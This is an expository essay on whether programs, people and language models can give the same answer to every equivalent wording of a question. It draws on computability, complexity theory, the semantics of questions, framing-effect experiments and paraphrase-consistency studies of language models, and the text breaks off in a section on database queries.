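# Whether a computer can give the same answer to every equivalent wording of a question

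## What an invariant answer is

The same question can be worded in different ways. "What is 7 + 5?" and "What does adding five to seven give?" both ask for the same number, and a person who understands them answers 12 each time. Whether a computer can do the same for every equivalent wording is partly a mathematical matter. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that, for some kinds of description, no general method can always tell whether two descriptions describe the same thing. It is also a practical matter, because engineers now measure how often language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) change their answers when someone rephrases a question. Both lines of work rely on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

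*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with two short paragraphs about height. In the first, Lisa and John wonder who is taller. John's height is given first, as 178 cm, then Lisa's, as 179 cm, and the closing question mentions Lisa before John. In the second, they argue about who is taller, Lisa's height is given first, and the closing question mentions John before Lisa. Both questions can be answered by comparing the same two heights. An invariant answer is the same for both paragraphs, and the correct one is "Lisa".

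A wording is the particular string of symbols in which someone puts a question. Write x ~ y when the wordings x and y ask the same question. For this to sort wordings into questions, ~ has to be an equivalence relation: every wording is equivalent to itself, the order of the pair makes no difference, and if x ~ y and y ~ z then x ~ z. The wordings then fall into classes that do not overlap, one class for each question, and any other member of a wording's class is a reformulation of it. Now let f(x) be the answer that a program gives to the wording x. The program's answers are invariant when the following holds:

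if x ~ y then f(x) = f(y).

An invariant program must give equivalent wordings the same answer, but it may also give different questions the same answer, such as "yes" to both "Is 4 even?" and "Is 6 even?" The condition has no content until we specify which wordings count as equivalent. Every interesting standard lies between two extremes. Counting only identical strings as equivalent makes every program that always gives the same reply to the same string invariant, while counting all wordings as equivalent leaves only programs that give one fixed reply to everything.

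### Four abilities that come apart

Let A(x) be the set of correct answers to the question that x expresses. Correctness depends on the question and not on how someone puts it, so A(x) = A(y) whenever x ~ y. With that notation, four abilities are worth keeping separate:

- answering invariantly: f(x) = f(y) whenever x ~ y;
- answering correctly: f(x) belongs to A(x) for every wording x;
- recognising equivalence: given any two wordings x and y, reporting correctly whether x ~ y;
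- consistent reasoning: always halting with an answer and, if f(x) belongs to A(x) for one wording of a question, having f(y) belong to A(y) for every other wording y of it.

The last definition is from Bastounis and colleagues. It is conditional, so a program that gets every wording of a question wrong does not violate it.

A crude program could reply with whichever name comes first in the closing question. It would reply "Lisa" to the first paragraph about Lisa and John, which is right, but "John" to the second. The program has none of the four abilities, yet anyone who tried only the first wording would mark it correct.

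A program that always says "yes" is invariant, since it gives the same reply to every wording of a question such as "Is n even?". It is also a consistent reasoner, because if "yes" is right for one wording, it is right for all equivalent wordings. But the program is useless because it is wrong about every odd number. Invariance guarantees only that the wording has no influence on the answer, so an invariant program can ignore the question entirely.

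A program can answer every equivalent wording of a question correctly without being able to recognise that the wordings are equivalent, as an example from Bastounis and colleagues shows. Suppose someone describes a number *a* by a piece of computer code that produces approximations to *a*, as fine as anyone requests. The number 1 has infinitely many such descriptions; one piece of code might print 1.000… and another 0.999…. The question states that the number of polar bears in the Sahara equals zero times *a*, and asks how many there are. A program that replies 0 without reading the description is right on every wording, yet it has no way to tell whether two descriptions give the same number.

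Consistent reasoning is the weakest of the three abilities that concern answers, provided the program always halts. If an invariant program is correct on x, and y is a reformulation of x, then f(y) = f(x), which belongs to A(x) = A(y), so the program is also correct on y. A program that is correct on every wording trivially reasons consistently. But a program can reason consistently without being invariant. Asked to name a prime number, it might reply 2 to one wording and 7 to another, both of which are correct. Or it might answer 13 to one wording of 7 + 5 and 11 to another. If it is never correct on that question, it still reasons consistently.

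If a yes-or-no question has one right answer, a program that answers one wording correctly gives the same answer to another wording exactly when it is correct there too. Numerical answers can both be correct and still differ. Bastounis and colleagues count an answer as correct when it lies within a fixed distance of a true solution. In their main theorem that distance is 0.1, so two correct answers to one question can differ by as much as 0.2. They informally describe consistent reasoning as giving the same correct solution to both wordings, but their formal definition requires only that both answers be correct. Using the formal definition, they prove that there are problems a program can solve correctly when each question comes in one chosen wording, but that no program that always answers can solve correctly in every wording.

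### What a program is, and what no program can do

A claim that no program can do something requires an exact definition of a program. Alan Turing gave the standard one in a 1936 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank. The machine scans one square at a time. It follows a finite table of rules that use the current state and the scanned symbol to determine which symbol it writes, how it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. One of the simplest examples has two states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it prints 0101… forever. Machines with longer tables can add numbers, search lists or compare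 strings.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so that no task counts as impossible merely for lack of memory or time. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step method. A proof that no Turing machine can do a task therefore applies to every computer that anyone could build.

Some machines halt and some, like the one above, never do, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, a machine could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem by trying one combination of whole numbers after another, halting if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could say whether this machine would halt. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which means that it never does.

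A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program halts on every input with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some program halts on exactly the inputs whose answer is yes. When the answer is no, that program runs forever, and a person watching it cannot tell whether the answer is no or the program has yet to halt. If a problem and the same problem with yes and no swapped are both semi-decidable, the problem is decidable, because one of the two programs must eventually halt when they are run side by side.

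The halting problem is to determine whether a given machine halts on a given input. It is semi-decidable, because one can run the machine and wait for it to halt. *Computability and Complexity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proves in a few lines that it is not decidable. Each machine's rule table is a finite string, so one can list all machines as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Let K be the set of numbers n such that Mₙ halts when started on n.

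1. Suppose that some machine in the list, M_d, halts on exactly the numbers that are not in K.
2. Start M_d on its own number, d. By the supposition, it halts if and only if d is not in K.
3. By the definition of K, it halts if and only if d is in K.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so M_d does not exist. Hence "does not halt" is not even semi-decidable. If a program could decide halting, we could build M_d by running that program, then halting if it outputs "no" and looping forever if it outputs "yes". So no program can decide halting either. In Turing's own, slightly different argument, the machines computed the digits of real numbers and were meant to run forever. He proved that no machine can determine which of them go on printing digits without end.

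The theorem rules out a single program that answers correctly for every one of infinitely many machines. For any finite list of machines, some program gives all the right answers, because it can contain a table of them, even if nobody knows which answers belong in it. Despite undecidability, compilers and checking tools analyse most of the code that people write.

The halting problem also provides the missing case among the four abilities, in which a program can recognise equivalent wordings but can't answer every question correctly. The question "Does machine number n halt on n?" can be asked with n written in decimal or in binary, and two wordings are equivalent when they name the same n. A program can recognise every equivalence by converting both numerals to decimal and comparing them, but no program can answer all the questions correctly. By contrast, the questions in the polar bear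 example are trivial to answer, but no program can tell in general whether two pieces of code describe the same number.

### No program and no fast program

A decidable problem may still take too long to solve in practice. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, a program's running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. A program runs in polynomial time when this number is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such programs decide. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for the problems computers can solve in practice. A polynomial-time program that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is impractical, but natural problems in P tend to have small exponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a modern computer can solve a problem that takes 17n steps in under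 a minute even when n is a billion, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps can take longer than a human lifetime when n is a hundred.

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. One example is deciding whether some selection from a list of large numbers adds up exactly to a given target. A list of a hundred numbers has about 10³⁰ possible selections, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. But a selection that works, called a certificate, can be checked quickly by adding it up. Lecture slides from Princeton University define NP as the class of problems where every input with the answer "yes" has a certificate that a polynomial-time program can check, and inputs with the answer "no" have none. The certificate's length must be at most polynomial in the length of the input.

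In the class coNP, each "no" rather than each "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. "Does every selection miss the target?" belongs to coNP, because one selection that hits the target proves the answer is "no". It is an open problem whether every "yes" to that question also has a short proof, one that avoids going through all the selections.

Every problem in NP or coNP is decidable, since a program can try all possible certificates of the permitted length. The only obstacle is the time this takes. Theorists widely believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. The halting theorem, which rules out any program for the halting problem, is proved and holds on any hardware, whereas a claim that a problem in NP has no fast program usually rests on an unproved conjecture and concerns the worst inputs. Programs for one of the hardest problems in NP,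 finding values that make a logical formula true, often succeed on formulas with millions of variables and fail on certain small ones.

### The question in three versions

"Can a computer give the same answer to every equivalent wording?" can thus be read in two ways. If invariance is the only requirement, the answer is yes for every equivalence relation, because a program that always says "yes" meets it. The question is worth asking only if the program must also give different answers to at least some different questions, and then the answer depends on the relation.

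A stricter version requires the program to be correct as well as invariant. If each question has exactly one right answer, correctness guarantees invariance, since a program that is right on every wording must give equivalent wordings the same answer. But if a question has several right answers, a correct program may not be invariant. For example, suppose a number *a* is described by code, as before, and the question asks for a whole number less than 1 away from *a*. A program can run the code until it gives *a* to within a quarter, then round the result to the nearest whole number. The answer is always less than 1 from *a*, so this method is correct on every wording. But if *a* is exactly one half, one description may give 0.49 and another 0.51, and the method answers 0 to the first and 1 to the second. To be invariant as well, a program would have to give the same acceptable answer for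 every description of *a*.

The strictest version also requires the invariant, correct program to finish within a number of steps polynomial in the length of the wording. The length of the wording now matters, and equivalent wordings can differ enormously in length. For example, a question might ask for the smallest prime factor of a number. If the number is written as a row of strokes, trying every possible divisor takes time polynomial in the length of the row. If it is written in decimal, thirty digits can stand for up to 10³⁰ strokes, and the same method takes time exponential in the number of digits. Nobody has published a method for ordinary computers that provably runs in polynomial time on decimal numerals. Although the question and its answer are the same in both cases, the limit allows less time for the shorter wording, so a method can meet the limit on the long wording and miss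 it on the short one.

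## When two wordings ask the same question

A program's answers can be invariant only relative to a rule for deciding which wordings ask the same question, and several such rules are reasonable. The word "question" is also ambiguous. *Questions*, a handbook chapter by Groenendijk and Stokhof on interrogative sentences, distinguishes the sentence, the act of asking and the thing asked. Two people can ask the same thing with different sentences, but they perform different acts, and a listener may learn something from one act that they would not have learned from the other. Much of the disagreement over invariance is about whether a good reasoner should respond only to the thing asked or to the whole act.

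### Five standards of sameness

The table lists standards from finest to coarsest. Under a finer standard, fewer wordings are equivalent. The two questions in each row are equivalent under that row's standard but not under the one above it. For the top row, the finer standard is that only identical strings are equivalent.

| Standard | Two wordings are equivalent when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same string up to layout | they differ only in spacing, capitals or line breaks | "What is 7 + 5?" and "what is 7+5?" |
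| Synonymy | they have the same meaning | "Is gorse edible?" and "Is furze edible?" |
| Provable equivalence | a fixed set of axioms proves that they have the same correct answers | "Is the number of coins in this jar even?" and "Is the square of the number of coins in this jar even?" |
| Necessary equivalence | they have the same correct answers in every possible state of the world | "Is there water in the cup?" and "Is there H₂O in the cup?" |
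| Same correct answers | they have the same correct answers as things actually stand | "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" |

Gorse and furze are two names for the same shrub. The questions about coins are not synonymous, since only one mentions squaring, but a short proof shows that a whole number is even exactly when its square is. No such proof shows that water is H₂O, because chemists had to discover what water is. But many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that water could not have been anything else. The ordering in the table assumes that the axioms include the definitions of the words and contain only necessary truths. For some of the coarser standards, no program can correctly determine for every pair of wordings whether the pair meets the standard.

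The coarsest standard is not very useful for testing reasoning. One must already know the answers to both questions about Paris to tell that they meet it. It also makes "Is 4 even?" and "Is 6 even?" the same question.

Mathematics causes trouble higher up the table, because mathematical facts hold in every possible state of the world. "Is 4 even?" and "Is Fermat's last theorem true?" are therefore necessarily equivalent. They are also provably equivalent if the axioms are strong enough for Wiles's proof, since any two statements that the axioms prove are provably equivalent. Yet a child can answer the first question and not the second without being inconsistent. Sequoiah-Grayson (2006), in *Information Flow and Impossible Situations*, describes a classical theory of information that likewise treats logically equivalent sentences as carrying the same information, and logical truths as carrying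 none. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, objects that people often learn something from the logical consequences of what they already know.

A useful standard for mathematical questions must therefore be stricter than provable equivalence. One option is to count two wordings as the same question when they are about the same property of the same number. "Is 12 even?" then matches "Is the binary number 1100 even?" but not "Is 14 even?".

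### A question as a partition

Groenendijk and Stokhof also have a theory of the thing that someone asks. It starts from possible worlds, each of which is one complete way that things could be. A question divides the worlds into groups, called cells, so that every world belongs to exactly one cell. Two worlds share a cell when the complete true answer is the same in both. Linglib's *Questions/Partition.lean*, a formal version of the theory, gives the rule for questions such as "Who is P?". In words, it is:

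w and v share a cell if and only if exactly the same things are P in w as in v.

If John and Mary are the only people invited to a party, "Who is going to the party?" divides the possible worlds into four cells: both go, only John goes, only Mary goes, or neither goes. "Is John going to the party?" divides them into two cells, one where he goes and one where he doesn't. Each of the four cells lies inside one of the two, so a complete answer to the first question also answers the second. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* uses this pair to illustrate how one question can entail another. On this account, two wordings express the same question when each entails the other, because they then divide the worlds into the same cells.

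By this rule, "Who is going?" and "Who is staying away?" are the same question, since a full list of the people who go settles who stays away. But if John and Mary are the only people and only John goes, the short answer to the first is "John" and the short answer to the second is "Mary". "Is John going?" and "Is John staying away?" also divide the possibilities into the same two cells, although "yes" to one means "no" to the other. A program that answers such a pair correctly gives a different string for each wording, so it makes sense to call it invariant only if f(x) stands for what the answer conveys, such as that John is going and Mary is not.

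Researchers who test language models also need a rule for when two answers are the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models' confidence holds up under changes of language, uses an automated judge. It instructs the judge to treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest" as the same answer, as well as "Paris" and "The capital of France", and to ignore expressions of doubt such as "I think". "Paris" and "the capital of France" refer to the same city but are not synonyms. Read literally, the rule would accept "the capital of France" as a correct answer to "What is the capital of France?"

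A partition divides answers into cells that don't overlap, so it fits some questions badly. "Where can I buy a newspaper?", for example, has several satisfactory answers, and more than one can be true at once. In *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, Ciardelli (2017) proposes identifying a question with the conditions that resolve it, and argues that this covers more kinds of question while keeping the elegance of partitions. On this approach, two wordings express the same question when exactly the same information would resolve both.

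Partitions and resolution conditions over possible worlds cannot distinguish one mathematical question from another. "What is 7 + 5?" has the same answer in every world, so all worlds fall into a single cell. The same is true of "Is 91 prime?". The theory works well for questions about parties and newspapers, but anyone testing a program on arithmetic has to specify the equivalent wordings in some other way.

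### The case for invariance

If a question has one correct answer, the case for invariance is short: someone who gives two different answers to it is wrong at least once. Choices need a longer argument, because it is less clear what makes a choice wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two wordings describe the same options, with the same outcomes and the same probabilities.
2. Only the outcomes and their probabilities bear on which option is better.
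3. One of the options is better than the other.
4. So a person who picks one option under the first wording and the other under the second picks the worse option at least once.

The second premise has a long history. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that if a person's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on exactly how the options were offered, which he thought absurd. He added, in a phrase that *The Next Swan* quotes, that "a cunning better" could then make a book against the person, meaning a set of bets that the person would lose whatever happened. The economist Kenneth Arrow later used the logicians' word "extensionality" for the same idea, that a choice should depend on what the options are and not on how they are described. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called it invariance. In 1986 they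 described it as essential to any theory of how people ought to choose, and so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

People can choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read that under program A "200 people will be saved", while program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read that under program C "400 people will die", while program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Programs A and C have the same outcome, and B and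 D are the same gamble. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome over the gamble, compared with 22% in the second.

Each student saw only one wording, so none gave inconsistent answers. But if the groups were comparable, at least half the students would have chosen differently had they read the other wording.

The same pattern, caution about gains and risk-taking about losses, can leave people worse off. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people took both the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better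 whether they win or lose. Only 3% chose that combination, but when Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one.

### Are the two wordings equivalent?

Several researchers reject the first premise for the disease problem. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews their arguments. Anton Kühberger noticed that "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, whereas the gamble covers all 600. When he told participants that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the effect disappeared. David Mandel argued that people naturally read "200" as "at least 200", in which case the first wording describes a better outcome than the second. Bart Geurts proposed testing whether two phrases are synonymous by swapping one for the other in a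 longer sentence, whose meaning should stay the same. The two descriptions fail this test, because someone who says it is good that 200 people will be saved is not saying it is good that 400 will die.

McKenzie and colleagues give these arguments limited weight because similar effects occur with bets for money, where nobody would read a stated prize as a minimum. They also doubt that a difference in meaning matters if it gives the reader no information relevant to the choice. Still, Geurts's test shows that the two descriptions are not synonymous but meet a coarser standard, at least if "200" means exactly 200. Someone who demands the same choice in both cases is therefore using the coarser standard and needs a reason for it.

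### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, raised an objection that applies even when two wordings are logically equivalent. Anything that follows from a statement A also follows from an equivalent statement B. But a listener who hears A also learns that the speaker chose to say A. "The speaker said A" and "the speaker said B" are not logically equivalent, so different conclusions may follow from them.

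Sher and McKenzie state the point in terms of probability in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Let A and B be two equivalent wordings, and let C be a fact that matters to the listener. If speakers choosing between them are more likely to say A when C holds than when it does not, then C is more probable after the listener hears A than after hearing B.

One of their experiments measured how strongly a speaker's choice can depend on such a fact. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had a die with one black side and five white sides. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that the rarer colour could come up often. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of participants whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36%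 of those whose die had five. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up unexpectedly often.

A listener could use these figures to infer whether black is the rare colour. Suppose the listener starts out thinking that black is equally likely to be rare or common. On hearing "black came up three out of six times", the listener should raise the probability that black is rare to 83/(83 + 36), or about 70%. If the speaker had said "white" instead, the listener should lower it to 17/(17 + 64), or about 21%. Both statements describe the same six rolls, but the speaker's choice of colour is evidence, and a listener who drew the same conclusion from each statement would be ignoring it.

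A doctor who mentions a treatment's survival rate rather than its mortality rate may be hinting that it does better than the alternatives. Fisher's *Meaning and framing* (2020) examines whether such hints are part of what the words mean or only of how people use them. If they are part of the meaning, the two descriptions are not synonymous.

How much a wording reveals depends on the situation and on what the reader already knows. Leong (2018) studied pairs in which the speaker and listener had competing interests. In these pairs, speakers no longer chose their words according to what was unusually common, and listeners no longer drew conclusions from the choice. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people valued a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". The difference was much smaller among people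 who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably already knew what share of shots a typical player makes. The wording of a medical treatment's results affected these same people as much as everyone else.

It is less clear that hints of this kind explain the disease problem. Each version of that problem describes both options in the same terms, so the wording would have to reveal something that favours one option. Sher and McKenzie found in a preliminary experiment that 81% of people who preferred the certain outcome described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But these people could describe each option separately, and they mostly described the gamble with a mixture of "saved" and "die", which the original problem did not use.

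Sher and McKenzie keep the principle of invariance but replace logical equivalence with information equivalence, under which two wordings count as the same only if the choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. Almost any change of wording reveals something about the speaker, so almost no two wordings would be equivalent if all of that information counted. Restricting the standard to relevant information avoids this problem, but the drawback is that someone has to establish what is relevant to each decision.

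### When there is no single best answer

A person may also have no settled ranking of the options, which undermines the third premise. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who cares between two and three times as much about one quality of a product as about another, and has no more precise view than that. This person should prefer a product that scores (5, 5) on the two qualities to one that scores (4, 6), because one extra point on the first quality is worth at least two on the second. But the person's values don't settle whether (5, 5) is better than (4, 7.5), since the extra point may be worth more or less than the 2.5 points lost. Someone who chooses one of these products under one description and the other under a different description isn't necessarily making a mistake.

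The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and defends some framing effects as rational. As McKenzie and colleagues summarise him, a person torn between conflicting values ought to consider a decision from several points of view, and different descriptions can bring these out. Their example is Sartre's student, who could leave France to fight the Nazis or stay with his mother. Describing the choice in terms of duty to his country favours leaving, while describing it in terms of duty to a parent favours staying. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple gambles like the disease problem.

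Both arguments concern questions with more than one acceptable answer. On either argument, a person who chooses differently under the two descriptions is like the program that, when asked for a prime, replies 2 to one wording and 7 to another. The answers vary, but the reasoning is still consistent in the sense of Bastounis and colleagues. Neither argument applies to a person who gives two answers to "What is 7 + 5?", because that question has only one correct answer.

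Kahneman and Tversky proposed settling disputes about equivalence by letting the people making the choice decide whether the differences in wording matter. They reported that participants wanted to answer consistently and were puzzled when they had not. Other evidence is more mixed. Deborah Frisch asked people who had chosen differently in the two versions of the disease problem whether the versions should be treated the same, and 69% agreed in one experiment but only 47% in another. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When the two descriptions were shown side by side, 15% of all participants changed a rating. Arguments for and against invariance then led only 2% to make a change.

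### Competent speakers who miss synonyms

So far, the person answering has known, or could easily have worked out, that the two wordings describe the same thing. Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that someone can understand two names without realising that they name one object. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star. Both are the planet Venus, but astronomers had to discover that. One could answer that the names differ in meaning, so "Is Hesperus a planet?" and "Is Phosphorus a planet?" are not synonymous.

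Kripke's puzzle of 1979 is harder to answer in that way. Pierre grows up in France and, from what he hears, comes to believe "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He does not realise that this city is Londres, so he says yes when asked in French whether London is pretty and no when asked in English. By ordinary tests he understands both questions, and he has made no error in logic. Kripke noted that the same thing can happen within one language to a person who learns "gorse" and "furze", two names for the same plant, on separate occasions.

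Giving the same answer to all synonymous wordings therefore requires knowledge as well as skill in language and logic. A defender of invariance can accept this. Pierre's two answers can't both be right, and even someone who has never seen London can tell that at least one is wrong by comparing them. This doesn't settle whether Pierre deserves criticism for the mistake.

### The demand on language models

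Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, apply invariance to a model's confidence as well as to its answers. They write [x] for the class of prompts that mean the same as x, and [y] for the class of answers that mean the same as y. Ideal confidence is then

c([x], [y]) = the probability that [y] is the correct answer to [x].

The definition mentions only classes, so two phrasings of the same question must receive the same confidence. Matta and colleagues call this requirement prompt semantic invariance. If prompts x and x′ are equivalent, any estimate of confidence should give the same value for (x, y) as for (x′, y). They cite Ramsey in support and do not assume that actual models meet the condition.

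To measure how much a model's confidence changes between equivalent wordings, researchers took 1,500 facts, each in two phrasings from a collection called ParaRel. They drew sixteen answers to each phrasing from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. This figure differed by 0.163 on average between the two phrasings. The gap was only about 0.025 for two other methods, which had the model state a probability or judge whether its answer was true, but this was largely because both methods nearly always gave a confidence close to 1.

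Part of the 0.163 must be chance. If a model had a 50% chance of giving its favourite answer under each phrasing, two independent batches of sixteen answers would still differ by about 0.14 on average. But chance doesn't seem to explain all of it. In a further test on six models, Matta and colleagues found that the spread in confidence across all the phrasings of a fact rose from 0.44 to 0.51 when they increased the number of answers from four to sixteen, whereas random variation should have shrunk.

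The requirement also has the problem that Sher and McKenzie found in human experiments. A model that takes the act of asking into account would estimate the probability that [y] is correct given that the asker chose the wording x. This estimate is the same for two equivalent wordings if the asker's choice between them is independent of the correct answer. The choice is independent in the ParaRel test, where the phrasings come from fixed templates, but it may not be in conversation.

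The wording of a question can reveal the asker's expertise. A parent might ask "Is aspirin unsafe for a child with chickenpox?", and a doctor "Is aspirin contraindicated in paediatric varicella?". The correct answer to both is yes, because aspirin can cause a rare but dangerous illness in such children. A good reply to the parent might add which medicine to use instead, while the doctor may want the evidence. Prompt semantic invariance allows for this, because the judge that Matta and colleagues use sorts replies only by their final answer. It forbids giving the two askers different verdicts, or expressing more confidence in the verdict to one than to the other.

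The rule about confidence is more doubtful. If doctors mostly asked about drugs that turn out to be dangerous, there would be some reason for a model with uncertain information about aspirin to give "yes" a higher probability when the question used medical language. A model with the facts about aspirin wouldn't need that hint, just as the basketball experts gained little from the words "made" or "missed".

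With other questions, the asker's identity or purpose changes the correct answer. The answer to "Is this bridge strong enough?" may be yes if the wording shows that the asker is a cyclist and no if it shows a lorry driver. The two wordings are then different questions and belong in different classes, so a model that answered them alike would be making a mistake. A test of invariance should therefore also check whether answers change when they ought to. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) examines both by testing how estimates of uncertainty respond to harmless changes of presentation and, separately, to changes in the evidence. The estimates were mostly stable when only the phrasing changed, but they shifted materially when the same evidence was reordered.

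## Which equivalences a program can decide or check

Once someone has fixed a standard of sameness, recognising equivalent wordings means deciding, for any given x and y, whether x ~ y. Depending on the standard, this may take only two multiplications or be impossible for any program. Comparing descriptions tends to get harder as the notation can express more.

### From fractions to regular expressions

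The fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when a × d = b × c. For 84/126 and 2/3, both products are 252. Multiplication takes polynomial time, so a program can compare fractions with thousands of digits almost instantly.

Algebraic formulas are harder to compare, because a short formula can stand for an enormous number of terms. Two polynomial formulas are equivalent when multiplying everything out leaves the same terms. But (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(xₙ + yₙ) expands into 2ⁿ terms, which no computer could write out for n = 100. Instead, a program can substitute random numbers for the variables and compare the results. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the risk of error. Let P be the difference between the two polynomials, and suppose that P is not zero and has degree d, meaning that no term multiplies more than d variables together, counting repeats. If the program draws each variable's value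 independently and uniformly from a set S of numbers, then

probability that P comes out as 0 ≤ d / (number of members of S).

With one variable, this holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The general proof adds one variable at a time.

For example, (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy, which has degree 2. If x and y are drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the lemma implies that the two formulas agree with a probability of at most 2/100. The exact figure is 1.99%, since they agree only when x or y is 0. Drawing 37 and 52 gives 7,921 for one formula and 4,073 for the other, which proves that they differ. The chance that ten independent draws all miss the difference is at most 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. Equivalent formulas agree on every draw, so the method can only err by accepting a false identity. No one knows whether a method without random choices can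 be fast for every formula.

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic when some one-to-one matching of their vertices turns the edges of one into the edges of the other. For example, one graph might have the edges AB, BC, CD and DA, and another the edges 13, 32, 24 and 41. Matching A with 1, B with 3, C with 2 and D with 4 turns the first list into the second. Trying every matching is impractical for large graphs, since two graphs with 20 vertices each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings.

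Babai (2015), in *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time*, presented a much faster method, which takes time at most exp((log n)ᶜ) on graphs with n vertices, for some constant c. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n if c is greater than 1, but far more slowly than the previous best, exp(O(√(n log n))), which Eugene Luks established in 1983. Such methods sort the vertices of both graphs into groups, so that a vertex can match only vertices in the corresponding group. For instance, a vertex with three edges can match only another vertex with three edges. Babai showed that, in a precise sense, a single family of highly symmetric graphs, the Johnson graphs, is the only obstacle to splitting the problem this way. *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (2020) describes a later method that is even faster when no vertex has many edges, but treats the exact difficulty of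 the problem as a major open question.

Propositional formulas combine statements using "and", "or", "not" and "if". Two formulas are equivalent when they have the same truth value whatever the truth values of their statements. The table compares "if p then q" with two other formulas.

| p | q | if p then q | if not q then not p | if q then p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
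| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | true |

"If p then q" and "if not q then not p" have the same truth value in every row of a truth table, so they are equivalent. "If q then p" differs from both in the two rows where only one of p and q is true, and either row is enough to prove that it isn't equivalent to them. A table for n statements has 2ⁿ rows, and every known method for checking equivalence takes exponential time on some formulas. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is coNP-complete, which means that the problem is in coNP and every other problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for comparing formulas would therefore give fast methods for all of those problems. It would also give a fast way to check whether a formula can ever be true, because a formula that can't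 is equivalent to "p and not p".

Programmers use regular expressions to describe sets of strings. In this notation, a|b matches either letter, and a star allows any number of repetitions, including none. Two expressions are equivalent when they match the same strings. For example, (a|b)* and (a\*b\*)* both match every string of a's and b's. A program can decide equivalence by converting each expression into a machine with finitely many states that reads one letter at a time. It then runs both machines on the same letters and searches for a pair of states in which one machine accepts and the other rejects. The search ends because the number of pairs is finite, but that number can be exponential in the length of the expressions.

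In the early 1970s Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed that deciding whether two regular expressions match the same strings is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP and coNP. The problem is hard partly because two short expressions can first differ on a very long string. For example, an expression containing 209 letters can match every string of a's except those whose length is divisible by all of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The expression aa* matches every string of one or more a's, so the two first differ on a string of 30,030 a's.

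### Database queries

A database query is literally a question: a program reads it, searches some tables and returns a list of answers. Two queries are equivalent when they return the same answers on every possible database. Suppose a company's database records who manages whom, and write M(x, y) for "x manages y". Here are two queries:

- Q₁, "Who manages somebody?": list every x such that, for some y, M(x, y).
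- Q₂, "Who manages somebody who has a manager?": list every x such that, for some y and z, M(x, y) and M(z, y).

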